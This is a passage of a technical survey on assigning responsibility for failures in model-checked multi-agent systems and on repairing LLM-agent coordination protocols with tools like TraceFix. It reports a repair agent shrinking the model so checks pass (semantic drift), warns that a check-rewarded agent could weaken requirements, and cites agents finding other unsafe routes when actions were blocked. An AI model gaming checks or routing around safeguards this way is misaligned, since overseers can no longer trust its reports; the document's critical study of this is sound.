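Grouping states can save a lot of time. A model of four dining philosophers has 180 states, too many for the exact method. When the states were grouped by whose turn it is, the 2024 tool took less than a millisecond to find that all four philosophers were equally responsible for the deadlock. The tool also combined grouping with sampling on a file-transfer protocol with 5,192 states. Sampling individual states for 60 seconds gave totals below 1. Grouping the states by the part of the file being sent produced 64 groups, and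 one second of sampling then gave a standard deviation of 0.0006.

### Refining the groups automatically

Choosing groups by hand requires some idea of where the fault might be. Baier, Klatt and colleagues published an algorithm in 2025, and later extended it, that starts with large groups and splits them only where necessary:

1. Put all states into one group.
2. Find every group that can turn a losing coalition of other groups into a winning one.
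3. If each of these groups contains a single state, stop.
4. Otherwise, split at least one of the larger ones and return to step 2.

The algorithm always stops, because every round adds a group and the number of states is finite. Baier, Klatt and colleagues prove that the single states found in step 3 are exactly the states with positive shares, so the program can calculate the shares from coalitions of these states alone.

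The speed depends on how the program splits the groups. Suppose a coalition C loses alone but wins together with group B. The program finds the set of states from which the player Safe can win with B's help but not without it. The frontier consists of the states in B that belong to this set and have an arrow leading out of the set. B's choices can matter at these states, so the program splits off one of them. For safety properties, the frontier always contains at least one state with a positive share, though it may also contain states with none.

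In the worked example, the model has ten ordinary states, s₀ to s₉, and one bad state.

| Round | Group to split | Frontier | State split off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 11 states | s₃, s₆, s₈ | s₃ |
| 2 | all except s₃ | s₆, s₈ | s₆ |
| 3 | all except s₃ and s₆ | s₂ | s₂ |
| 4 | all except s₂, s₃ and s₆ | s₈ | s₈ |

After the fourth round, the remaining seven states make no difference as a group, so the algorithm stops. States s₂ and s₃ can each win alone, while s₆ and s₈ can win only together. If the four join in random order, s₆ makes the difference only when s₈ comes first and s₆ second, which has a probability of 1/4 · 1/3 = 1/12. With the order reversed, s₈ also gets 1/12. States s₂ and s₃ share the remaining responsibility equally, with 5/12 each. The final calculation involves 16 coalitions, compared with up to 2,048 for all 11 states.

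Baier, Klatt and colleagues measured the effect on nine models, with a time limit of 60 seconds. A player is a single state or a group of states. The program first removes states that obviously have no share of the responsibility.

| Model | Players | Players with a positive share | Time without refinement | Time with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining philosophers | 22 | 22 | 0.73 s | 0.91 s |
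| Railway station | 27 | 24 | 25.9 s | 7.7 s |
| Generals | 38 | 20 | over 60 s | 0.96 s |
| Medical laboratory | 53 | 2 | over 60 s | 23.1 s |
| Artificial model with one decisive state | 332,999 | 1 | over 60 s | 1.7 s |

Refinement helps most when few players matter. It saves nothing for the philosophers, where every player has a positive share of the responsibility, and would save nothing for the two-lock model, where all three states with a choice matter. The strongest result comes from a model built so that few players matter.

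The settings can matter as much as the algorithm. The program ran out of time on all nine models when it split off random states instead of using the frontier. In a stress test with 100 players, only one of them responsible, it failed when it started with one group but finished in 13 milliseconds when it started with five random groups. A developer whose model times out should try other settings before giving up.

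### Requirements other than safety

When Baier, Klatt and colleagues apply the method to infinite runs, they require the failing run to be a path followed by a loop, with no state repeated before the loop starts again. Each state on the run then has only one observed next step, so the engraving works as it does for a finite run.

One requirement in the two-lock example is that the developer agent obtains both locks infinitely often. In the failing run, the test-runner agent repeats its rounds forever. To meet the requirement, a coalition has to move from (0,0) to (1,0) and then to (2,0). In the pessimistic version, it must control both (0,0) and (1,0), so each has a 1/2 share of the responsibility. State (0,1) has a share of 0, even though it is on the failing run and has a choice, because neither of its options helps the developer agent. In the optimistic version, (0,0) has all of the responsibility.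 The pessimistic shares fit the earlier finding that the developer agent needs two turns in a row, starting when both locks are free.

How hard responsibility is to compute depends on the requirement. If a target state only has to occur once, the positive optimistic shares are all equal and a program can compute them in polynomial time, as with safety. If target states must occur infinitely often, a program can still find the responsible states in polynomial time, but computing their exact shares may involve counting exponentially many minimal winning coalitions. Baier, Klatt and colleagues also consider parity requirements, which number the states and require the highest number that occurs infinitely often to be even. They leave open whether a program can find the optimistically responsible states for these in polynomial time. For all three requirements, the pessimistic version has the same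 complexity as for safety.

### Modules, values and actions as players

To give a component a share of the responsibility, the developer has to decide which choices belong to it. Assigning it a group of states is not enough, because several components may be able to move in the same state. Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann solve this by adding a scheduler that picks a component, which then makes its own choice.

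Their construction works on programs made of modules. It adds a variable called "active", which is 0 while the scheduler chooses and otherwise holds the number of the chosen module or joint action (a step that several modules take together). All states with the same value of "active" form one player. Joint actions have their own players because they do not belong to a single module. The scheduler may pick only a module or joint action that can move, since the construction would otherwise introduce new deadlocks.

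Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann prove that adding the scheduler does not change whether the model can reach a bad state. They warn that the result does not hold for temporal properties in general, so a developer who checks a liveness property can't rely on the proof.

The results vary widely between models.

| Model | Scheduler | Joint actions | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating-bit message protocol | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
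| File-transfer protocol | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three generals, original model | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three generals, with decisions and messages as separate steps | 0.08 | 0 | 0.92 |

As in the earlier dining philosophers example, separating each decision from the joint action that follows it moves much of the responsibility away from the scheduler, in this case to the generals. In the file-transfer protocol, the same joint action can happen in several ways, so a choice remains after the scheduler has picked that action. Before concluding from a share of 0 that a module is fine, the developer should check that the model lets the module make its own decisions.

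The developer can also group states by the value of a variable, such as a module's current position in its code. Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann tried this on a file-transfer protocol in which a sender transmits a message in pieces and retries if a piece gets lost. In the counterexample, the first piece fails repeatedly until the sender reaches its retry limit. The position where the sender waits for an acknowledgement received 2/3 of the responsibility, and the positions for sending the next piece and for retransmitting received 1/6 each.

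This was surprising because the sender has no choice while it waits. A second analysis, which also considered the channel's position, found that all the responsible choices came at the start of a transmission in the channel, where the channel can lose the piece. The first grouping had listed the channel's choices under the sender's position. A software agent waiting for a tool could be assigned a large share of the responsibility in the same misleading way.

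A third option makes each kind of action a player. The construction replaces each state with a series of yes-or-no decisions about whether to allow each action, and an opponent picks the next step if the other players leave the choice open. In one example, a puzzle box shows 0 and has three buttons, which add 2, multiply by 6 and add 1, or square the number. It opens if it shows 60 after exactly 20 presses. The second button always gives an odd number, and the other two never turn an odd number into an even one, so the second button has a share of 0. The other two have 1/2 each because the solution needs both. For an agent, the actions could be its tools, and the shares would indicate which tools it needs access to in order to avoid a bad state.

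### A faulty centrifuge

Baier, Klatt and colleagues combined modules with refinement to find a bug in a model of a medical laboratory. Ten centrifuges test samples for infection by letting each sample soak into a strip for three minutes. Infected samples advance 2 or 3 centimetres per minute, and clean ones 0 or 1. A centrifuge reports an infection if the sample has advanced at least 4 centimetres, so the correct procedure always gives the right answer.

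The model of the laboratory has hundreds of lines of code and about 1.7 million states. The laboratory must eventually process all samples, and the numbers of clean and infected results must match the samples. The model checker found a violation with too many clean results. Even with modules and joint actions treated as players, there were still 53 players, too many to try every coalition.

With refinement, the tool took less than 30 seconds and assigned the scheduler and Centrifuge 5 half the responsibility each. The scheduler could have avoided the error by never using Centrifuge 5, and Centrifuge 5 could have avoided it by waiting the full three minutes. The centrifuge's code used ≤ instead of = to test whether three minutes had passed, so it could stop early. After one minute, an infected sample has advanced at most 3 centimetres, and the centrifuge would report it as clean.

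This convincingly shows that the method can narrow the search, since the developer has to read one module instead of all of them. But it is a single case, and the bug suited the method because Centrifuge 5 could either stop early or wait. If the code had always stopped after one minute, Centrifuge 5 could not have avoided the wrong result for an infected sample. The scheduler would then probably have been assigned all the responsibility, as it is in the two-lock model with fixed lock orders.

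### The two agents as players

For the two-lock example, the developer can treat the agents as players who each choose a lock order. If an agent outside the coalition keeps its order from the failing run, either agent can avoid the deadlock alone by switching to the other's order, and the two together can avoid it by choosing any matching orders. The table compares this assumption with a stricter one, in which an agent outside the coalition may respond with whichever order causes a deadlock.

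| Coalition | The other agent keeps its observed order | The other agent may choose any order |
|---|---|---|
| neither agent | loses | loses |
| developer agent | wins | loses |
| test-runner agent | wins | loses |
| both agents | wins | wins |

The coalition starts winning when the first agent joins under the first assumption, and when the last agent joins under the second. Each agent is equally likely to join first or last, so each has a share of 1/2 in both cases.

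The shares of 1/2 are fairer to the agents than the earlier 2/3, which went to whichever agent the model allowed to choose its order second. However, the repair depends on the assumption. Under the first, one team can change only its own agent, while under the second the teams have to agree on an order. A developer who sees only the shares can't tell which assumption applies, so the list of winning coalitions is more useful here.

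The shares also depend on which components are players in the game. Under the first assumption, if the developer adds a scheduler that can let one agent finish, there are three players that can each avoid the deadlock alone, and each gets a share of 1/3. The agents' shares fall even though their code has not changed.

### Agents whose choices have probabilities

So far, every coalition has either won or lost. With language models and unreliable networks, a better choice may only make the failure less likely. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) defines shares of responsibility for this case. The agents act at the same time, and each has a strategy that gives the probability of every action in every state. The shares refer to these strategies rather than to a single failing run.

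For a set of agents A, they define

v(A) = the lowest probability of the failure that the other agents can achieve while the agents in A keep their strategies.

Unlike in the earlier games, the coalition's members keep doing what they did while all the other agents try to prevent the failure. An agent's share of responsibility is again its Shapley value, which here is the average increase in the probability of failure when that agent joins the coalition.

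In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow, and neither brakes. If they brake, the first car fails to stop with a probability of 0.2 and the second with a probability of 0.6. They crash if neither stops.

| Cars that keep not braking | Probability of a crash if the others brake |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.12 |
| first car | 0.6 |
| second car | 0.2 |
| both | 1 |

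The first car's share is ½ · (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ · (1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second car's is ½ · (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ · (1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The first car has the larger share because its brakes would have been more likely to prevent the crash. The total is 0.88 instead of 1 because a 0.12 risk of a crash would have remained even if both cars had braked. A total below 1 is therefore correct here, although it indicates a problem in the sampling method.

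This approach can distinguish between the two agents in the lock example. Suppose they deadlock with probability p in each round when their orders differ, and never when the orders match. The developer can tell either agent to switch its order, but the developer agent follows this instruction 90 per cent of the time and the test-runner agent 50 per cent. The best plan is to instruct only the developer agent, which leaves a risk of 0.1p. Under the definition, the developer agent's share of responsibility is 0.65p and the test-runner agent's is 0.25p. Either switch alone would be a correct repair, but the developer agent has the larger share because instructing it is more likely to work.

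Mu and Najib prove that the shares add up to the avoidable part of the risk, that agents with identical contributions get equal shares, and that an agent who makes no difference gets 0. They also add the shares to a temporal logic, so that a developer can check statements like "this agent's share is at most 0.3". Checking needs only polynomial memory, but the logic is limited to failures within a fixed number of steps. The developer also needs the probabilities, which is a larger practical obstacle. For a language model, these would have to come from repeated samples, and the shares could change with the prompt.

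### From a responsible component to a line of code

In their 2024 paper, Baier and colleagues left open how to trace responsible states back to the model's source code, because states do not correspond directly to lines of code. Later work partly solves this by assigning shares of responsibility to modules, variable values and actions, which all appear in the code. Baier, Klatt and colleagues have also connected their tool to PMC-VIS, a browser-based viewer for models written in the language of the model checker PRISM. Its editor highlights the modules and actions with positive shares and displays their shares when the user points at them.

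The tool does not assign shares of responsibility to individual conditions or expressions. In the laboratory example, the editor highlighted Centrifuge 5, but a person still had to read the module and notice the ≤. Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann suggest a finer division that treats the same action as a different player in each state. This could show when an action matters, but not which part of its code is wrong.

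The highlighted text also belongs to the model, but the developer has to repair the real program. A tool that builds the model from code could record which statement each state came from. CaMeLoT, for instance, turns each statement of an agent's plan into a few states, so the link exists during translation. With a handwritten model like the two-lock one, the developer has to match states to statements. Even a perfect link may lead only to lines that are already correct, as it would for state (1,0).

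## Repairing the fault and checking again

Even if every line of code looks correct on its own, the developer has to change something to remove the failure. Responsibility shares and comparisons with passing runs can suggest where, and the checker can then test the change. A careful repair has five steps:

1. Choose the component to change.
2. Make one change.
3. Run the whole check again, with every component and every property.
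4. Keep the old failing run as a test.
5. Confirm that the model still allows the behaviour the task needs.

### Choosing a change and testing it

In the two-lock example, reversing either agent's lock order removes the reported deadlock, so the choice depends on the rest of the system. Suppose a release agent also takes BUILD and then REPO, like the test-runner agent. If the developer reverses the test-runner agent's order, the release agent can still deadlock with the developer agent, and it can now deadlock with the test-runner agent too. Reversing the developer agent's order instead removes every deadlock. Both repairs would pass a check of only the two agents in the counterexample, which is why the third step includes every component.

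Another option is to remove the competition for a lock. Xia and colleagues mention coding tools that give each agent its own copy of the repository, so that no agent has to wait for it. This doesn't work for resources that can't be copied, such as a laboratory instrument.

The developer should make one change at a time because two repairs that each work alone can cancel out, as they do when both agents reverse their lock order. Also, if the check passes after several changes, the developer can't tell which were necessary.

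The new check covers every run of the model, but the old failing run remains useful because the developer can replay it on the real agents. Before the repair, pausing the developer agent after it took REPO made both agents hang. If the test-runner agent now asks for REPO first, it waits for the developer agent to finish and then finishes too. The developer should store this test as a list of actions, not as states such as (1,1), because after the repair, phase 1 of the test-runner agent means holding REPO instead of BUILD.

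The last step guards against repairs that prevent the failure only by stopping the system from doing its job. In *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2026) model three computers that must never have two leaders at once. In one version, a typo stops anything from happening, and the safety check still passes. Adding the requirement that some computer eventually becomes leader exposes the mistake.

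A simpler test is to ask the checker to confirm something that should be false. After repairing the two-lock model, the developer can check

□ ¬(d = 2),

which means that the developer agent never holds both locks. The checker should return a counterexample such as (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), which shows that the agent can still do its work. If the check passes instead, the repair has gone wrong. The same test with t = 2 covers the test-runner agent.

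This trick is useful in TLA+, which, as Mészáros and colleagues explain, can't directly express that something remains possible from every state. But the trick shows only that the agent can finish once from the initial state. To show that the agent keeps getting its turn, the developer needs a liveness property and a fairness assumption.

### How TraceFix repairs a protocol

The most detailed evidence on repairing teams of language-model agents comes from TraceFix, which Xia and colleagues presented in May 2026. CaMeLoT also returns counterexamples to the agent that wrote a plan, but TraceFix handles several agents running in parallel. It works as follows:

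1. A language model reads a description of the task and lists the agents, the locks and other shared resources, and the channels through which agents may send each other messages. This list is the topology. A program checks it for mistakes such as a channel to an agent that doesn't exist.
2. The language model writes each agent's coordination steps in PlusCal, a notation that resembles ordinary code and translates automatically into TLA+.
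3. TLC searches for deadlocks, for two agents holding the same lock, and for locks still held or messages still unread when all agents have finished.
4. If TLC finds a violation, a repair agent receives the failing run, the topology and the PlusCal code. It edits the code, and TLC checks the result.
5. Once TLC finds no violation, TraceFix copies each agent's steps into that agent's system prompt, its standing instructions. While the agents work, a monitor rejects any use of a lock or channel outside the topology.

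Task 6H contains almost exactly the two-lock deadlock. A developer agent holds REPO and waits for the build server, while an agent that runs builds and tests holds the build server and waits for REPO. The repair agent changed both agents so that the developer agent locks only REPO and the other locks only the build server, rather than reversing the order in which either agent takes its locks.

This removes the deadlock, but it also removes some protection. If builds read files directly from the shared repository, a build could now start while the developer agent is halfway through an edit. None of the properties TLC checked rules this out. Whether it matters depends on why the original protocol held both locks, so somebody has to find out the reason before accepting the repair.

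### Results on 48 tasks

Xia and colleagues built a benchmark of 48 tasks from 16 scenarios, including shared software development, medical consultation and semiconductor manufacturing. Each scenario has an easy, a medium and a hard version, with three to seven agents. Claude Opus 4.6 designed and repaired the protocols.

All 48 protocols eventually passed, 30 of them (62.5 per cent) at the first attempt. Another 11 needed one repair, four needed two, two needed three and one needed four. Easy tasks were much more likely to pass at the first attempt (14 of 16) than hard ones (4 of 16).

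The 29 repair attempts had these causes:

| Cause | Attempts | Did the repair agent have a failing run? |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock because an agent commits to one option before knowing which message will arrive | 7 | yes |
| Deadlock because a central agent stops while others still need it | 6 | yes |
| Other deadlocks | 7 | yes |
| TLC ran out of time | 5 | no |
| Syntax error in the PlusCal code | 3 | no |
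| Unread message at the end | 1 | yes |

In the first kind of deadlock, an agent might wait only for an approval when the other side is about to send a rejection. The approval never comes, and the agent never checks for the rejection. The repair is to wait for either message in a single step. An example of the second kind is Task 3H, where the data analyst finished before a researcher sent its last request.

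All nine tasks with locks but no channels passed at the first attempt, because the language model made every agent take locks in alphabetical order. Xia and colleagues conclude that every failure needing repair came from channels combined with retries, branches or handshakes. The lock cycle in Task 6H doesn't fit this conclusion. It suggests that a language model that can apply a standard lock order in a task only about locks may still get the order wrong in a task with many other details.

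The median check took less than a second and the longest took 57 seconds, on models with between 30 and 7.7 million states. But in the later test of message limits, one task, 11H, ran out of time even at the default limit. Xia and colleagues explain that some hard tasks finished in time only with a lower limit or a simpler model of retries. The figure of 48 out of 48 therefore includes protocols that TLC checked only in a reduced form.

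Designing, checking and repairing a protocol took about ten minutes on average and cost $4.33. Each run of the finished team took 93 seconds and cost $0.19. A single agent doing the same work in sequence took about 304 seconds and cost $0.10. A single agent has no other agent to deadlock with, so a developer who can accept the longer wait may not need a protocol.

### Repairs that weaken the task

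The five timeouts show how a repair loop can drift from the original task. The repair agent had no failing run to learn from and only needed to make the search smaller. It lowered the message limit or simplified retries in the model, while the real agents continued to retry. A pass on the changed model doesn't cover the runs it omits. Xia and colleagues call this semantic drift and acknowledge that it narrows what the check guarantees.

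Suppose the developer repairs the deadlock in the two-lock example by making the developer agent take BUILD first, as the test-runner agent does. When a build fails, the developer agent releases BUILD, keeps REPO while it corrects the code, and then requests BUILD again to retry. In the meantime, the test-runner agent can take BUILD and wait for REPO, so the agents deadlock again. A model that omitted the retry would still pass the check.

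Reversing the test-runner agent's order instead would still work with this retry, because that agent would then never hold BUILD without REPO. A developer can find this difference only by leaving the retry in the model.

It would be safer to treat a timeout as inconclusive and first try other ways of reducing the search, such as partial-order reduction or merging private steps. If the repair removes a branch or a retry, a person should decide whether the real system can do without it too. A list of required behaviours, checked after every repair, would catch some of these losses automatically. TraceFix doesn't check such a list. Its properties concern coordination, and Xia and colleagues state that the task's meaning and the output's quality are outside its scope.

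### How the protocols performed with real agents

To find out whether verified protocols help in practice, Xia and colleagues had teams of agents perform all 48 tasks in simulations. They compared four arrangements:

- **Monitored:** the agents follow the verified protocol in their prompts, and a monitor rejects operations outside the topology.
- **Prompt only:** the agents have the same tools and prompts based on the protocol, but the monitor checks only that a tool exists.
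- **Mediated:** a mediator handles all locks and messages for the agents, so they cannot break the coordination rules.
- **Chat only:** the agents coordinate in a shared chat room, without locks or channels.

Each arrangement ran every task three times at each of three fault levels (zero, one or two injected faults). With two language models, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano, this gave 3,456 runs. The table shows the results for gpt-5-mini. A livelock is a failure in which agents keep acting without making progress.

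| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective (%) | Average share of objectives met (%) | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 81.5 | 89.4 | 8.8 |
| Prompt only | 69.7 | 86.2 | 21.1 |
| Mediated | 44.7 | 78.4 | 4.5 |
| Chat only | 29.3 | 75.0 | 32.6 |

The mediated teams had the fewest deadlocks but met every objective in fewer than half of their runs. The mediator could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. Dantas and colleagues describe a similar problem in a study of agents that carry out transactions. Even when 94 per cent of unsafe actions were blocked, the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. That result comes from a single study and needs replication. Still, both results are good reasons to count completed tasks as well as deadlocks after a repair.

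With the weaker gpt-5-nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 percentage points for the monitored and mediated teams and by 30 to 36 points for the other two. Xia and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to the verified protocol. Their design doesn't support this, because the prompt-only teams also had prompts based on the protocol. They lacked enforcement while the agents were running. The comparison is therefore good evidence for the monitor but provides little evidence about the value of model checking.

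### Verified and unverified protocols under the same monitor

A second experiment tests model checking more directly. For each task, Xia and colleagues compared a protocol that had passed TLC with one that had failed, using the same monitor for both. They ran each version 135 times across the 15 tasks.

| Protocol | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock | Average completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the check | 42 of 135 (31.1%) | 72.6 |
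| Passed the check | 19 of 135 (14.1%) | 82.1 |

The difference between the versions was greatest when the simulation injected faults, which force agents to retry and so reach less common interleavings. It was also clear for tasks whose original fault was a deadlock. Among tasks repaired after a timeout, one showed no difference and another showed a moderate difference.

This is the best evidence in the study that the repair loop makes real agents fail less often. It is weaker than evidence from 270 independent runs would be, because each protocol accounts for nine runs and a few tasks could produce much of the difference. The researchers also built the benchmark, including the simulations that decide whether a run succeeds. They invite others to test TraceFix on independently designed tasks.

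Task 6H shows how hard it can be to connect a repair to its effect. The unverified protocol met every objective when there were no faults, but only 79.2 per cent with one fault and 70.8 per cent with two. The verified protocol met all of them in every case. Neither version deadlocked in any of its nine runs, so the improvement probably came from changes other than removing the lock cycle that TLC had found. The repair also stopped the reviewer agent from leaving after three approvals and added clearer instructions for retries.

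The 19 failures with verified protocols occurred even though the models of these protocols cannot deadlock. Some may be livelocks, which TLC did not check for. Others can occur when agents take steps out of order, which the monitor does not prevent. For example, in the repaired two-lock system, the test-runner agent could still request BUILD before REPO. Both locks are on its list, so the monitor would accept the request and the old deadlock could return.

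Xia and colleagues suggest that the monitor could track each agent's position in its protocol and reject steps that are out of order. They did not test this, and judging by the results for the mediated teams, a strict version might leave agents stuck when a tool fails. For the two locks, a narrower rule is enough. The lock service can refuse BUILD to any agent that doesn't already hold REPO. A refused agent holds no lock, so it blocks nobody and can start again in the right order.

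The language models in the study are no longer current, and it is hard to predict how newer ones would change the numbers. A newer model might write more protocols correctly at the first attempt, and newer agents might depart from their instructions less often. The monitor helped more with the weaker of the two models, so its advantage could shrink with stronger ones. The monitor permits steps in the wrong order regardless of the model.

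### Whether a repair agent needs to know who is responsible

TraceFix does not compute responsibility shares. In 21 of the 29 repair attempts, a failing run, the topology and the protocol's code were enough for the repair agent to reach a version that passed. In Task 3H, the agent repaired the analyst, which was not among the waiting agents, so it must have worked out something about the cause from the code.

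Conditions favoured this approach. One language model had written all the agents' protocols and could change any of them, so nobody had to decide which team should do the work. In Task 6H, for example, the repair agent could rewrite both sides of the lock cycle without anyone deciding which side was responsible. The protocols were also short, and checks took less than a minute, so a wrong guess wasted little time.

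However, the study cannot show that responsibility is useless, because none of its repair agents received this information. It also can't show how much the failing run contributed, because the experiment with 15 tasks compares protocols before and after repair. A repair agent might have done as well knowing only that some deadlock existed. In eight attempts, there was no failing run because of timeouts and syntax errors.

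A better experiment would give the same faulty protocols to three groups of repair agents. One group would receive only the verdict, another would also receive the failing run, and the third would receive the run and the responsibility shares. The researchers could then compare how many attempts each group made and how much required behaviour it removed.

Until someone runs such an experiment, it seems reasonable to start with only the failing run when the model is small and the developer controls every component. Computing responsibility is more likely to be worthwhile when each check takes hours, or when any of dozens of modules could be at fault, as in the medical laboratory with the faulty centrifuge. It may also help when several companies own the components and each can change only its own.

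### Coding agents that write formal models

TraceFix starts with a model and turns it into instructions for agents. A coding agent can also work in the other direction by reading existing code, writing a model of it and checking the model for faults. This approach attracted wide attention in September 2026 after Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, posted about it on X.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) summarises Cherny's account of having Claude Opus 5.5 model the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are faults that depend on timing.

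Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, accept that the bugs are real. But Cherny works for the company that makes the model, and his report is an anecdote with no comparison group. The same agent might have found some of the bugs just by reading the code.

Later tests show that this is a serious possibility. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Anthropic tested four methods on 21 known logic bugs in widely used software libraries. With only the source code, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them by reviewing the code and 8 by writing informal correctness proofs. When the researchers also supplied the property the code was supposed to satisfy, the figures rose to 20 and 21. Knowing the right property mattered much more than which of these two methods the model used. However, none of the four methods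 was model checking with TLA+, so the test doesn't show how well agents find faults in parallel systems by reading alone.

Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* supports the use of formal methods. It describes bugs in critical parts of the Monad blockchain that formal verification found and Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. This too is a developer's account of its own work, and the model is an older one.

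The main objection to the September reports is that, as Tolmach and Klaus put it, a proof establishes only that a theorem follows from a particular model and its assumptions. If a language model writes the model, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the first two, the proof may have little to do with the program.

A false step in arithmetic, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct answer is 45), shows how a specification can be wrong. A language model translated the step into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement is vacuously true and Lean accepts a proof of it. A repair agent rewarded only for passing the check could weaken a requirement in the same way, so it shouldn't be able to change the property and the code together without review.

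*SysMoBench*, a benchmark that tests whether AI can write formal models of large, complex systems, provides independent evidence of wrong models. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* reports results for 11 systems. Leading language models scored close to 100 per cent on syntax, but averaged about 46 per cent when the benchmark compared their formal models with recordings of the real system. In one case, Claude's model of Etcd, a database that keeps several servers consistent, closely resembled the appendix of a well-known research paper and had little to do with Etcd's own code.

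Another model merged two steps into one. When a ZooKeeper server receives a message from a later round of voting, it first updates its round number and then processes the message. The language model instead wrote a rule that blocked the message. This is similar to treating "check the lock" and "take the lock" as a single step, which can hide the two-lock deadlock.

Language models do better with the tools of a coding agent. The same article describes Claude Code and Codex as already strong at this kind of modelling, and reports full scores on conformance and invariants for Specula, a specialised agent. Specula's developers also built the benchmark, so independent tests would be more convincing. The comparison with recordings also can't assess code that never ran during the recording, and a rare deadlock is likely to involve such code.

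Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes a more careful procedure. Raft lets several servers agree on the same sequence of operations. The company, which sells testing tools, had Claude Fable 5.2 write TLA+ models of two Raft libraries that real products use. It then alternated between model checking, tests of the real code and attempts at proof. Each exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the models. The team corrected both until the proofs succeeded and every test run matched the model. People chose which features to include and reviewed the safety properties.

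Much larger proof projects address a different kind of fault. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Antithesis points out that this work covers only single-threaded code, which has no interleavings and so can't contain a deadlock like the one between the two agents.

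When a coding agent writes a model of an existing program, the model is most useful to the developer as a source of suspected failures to reproduce. Pi's *agent-formal-verify*, an add-on for coding agents based on the method Cherny promoted, links counterexamples to lines of source code and helps reproduce the bugs before fixing them. A failure reproduced in the real program is genuine even if the model is wrong elsewhere. A passing result needs further evidence that the model matches the code, and because any later change can make them differ, the developer has to compare them again after each repair.
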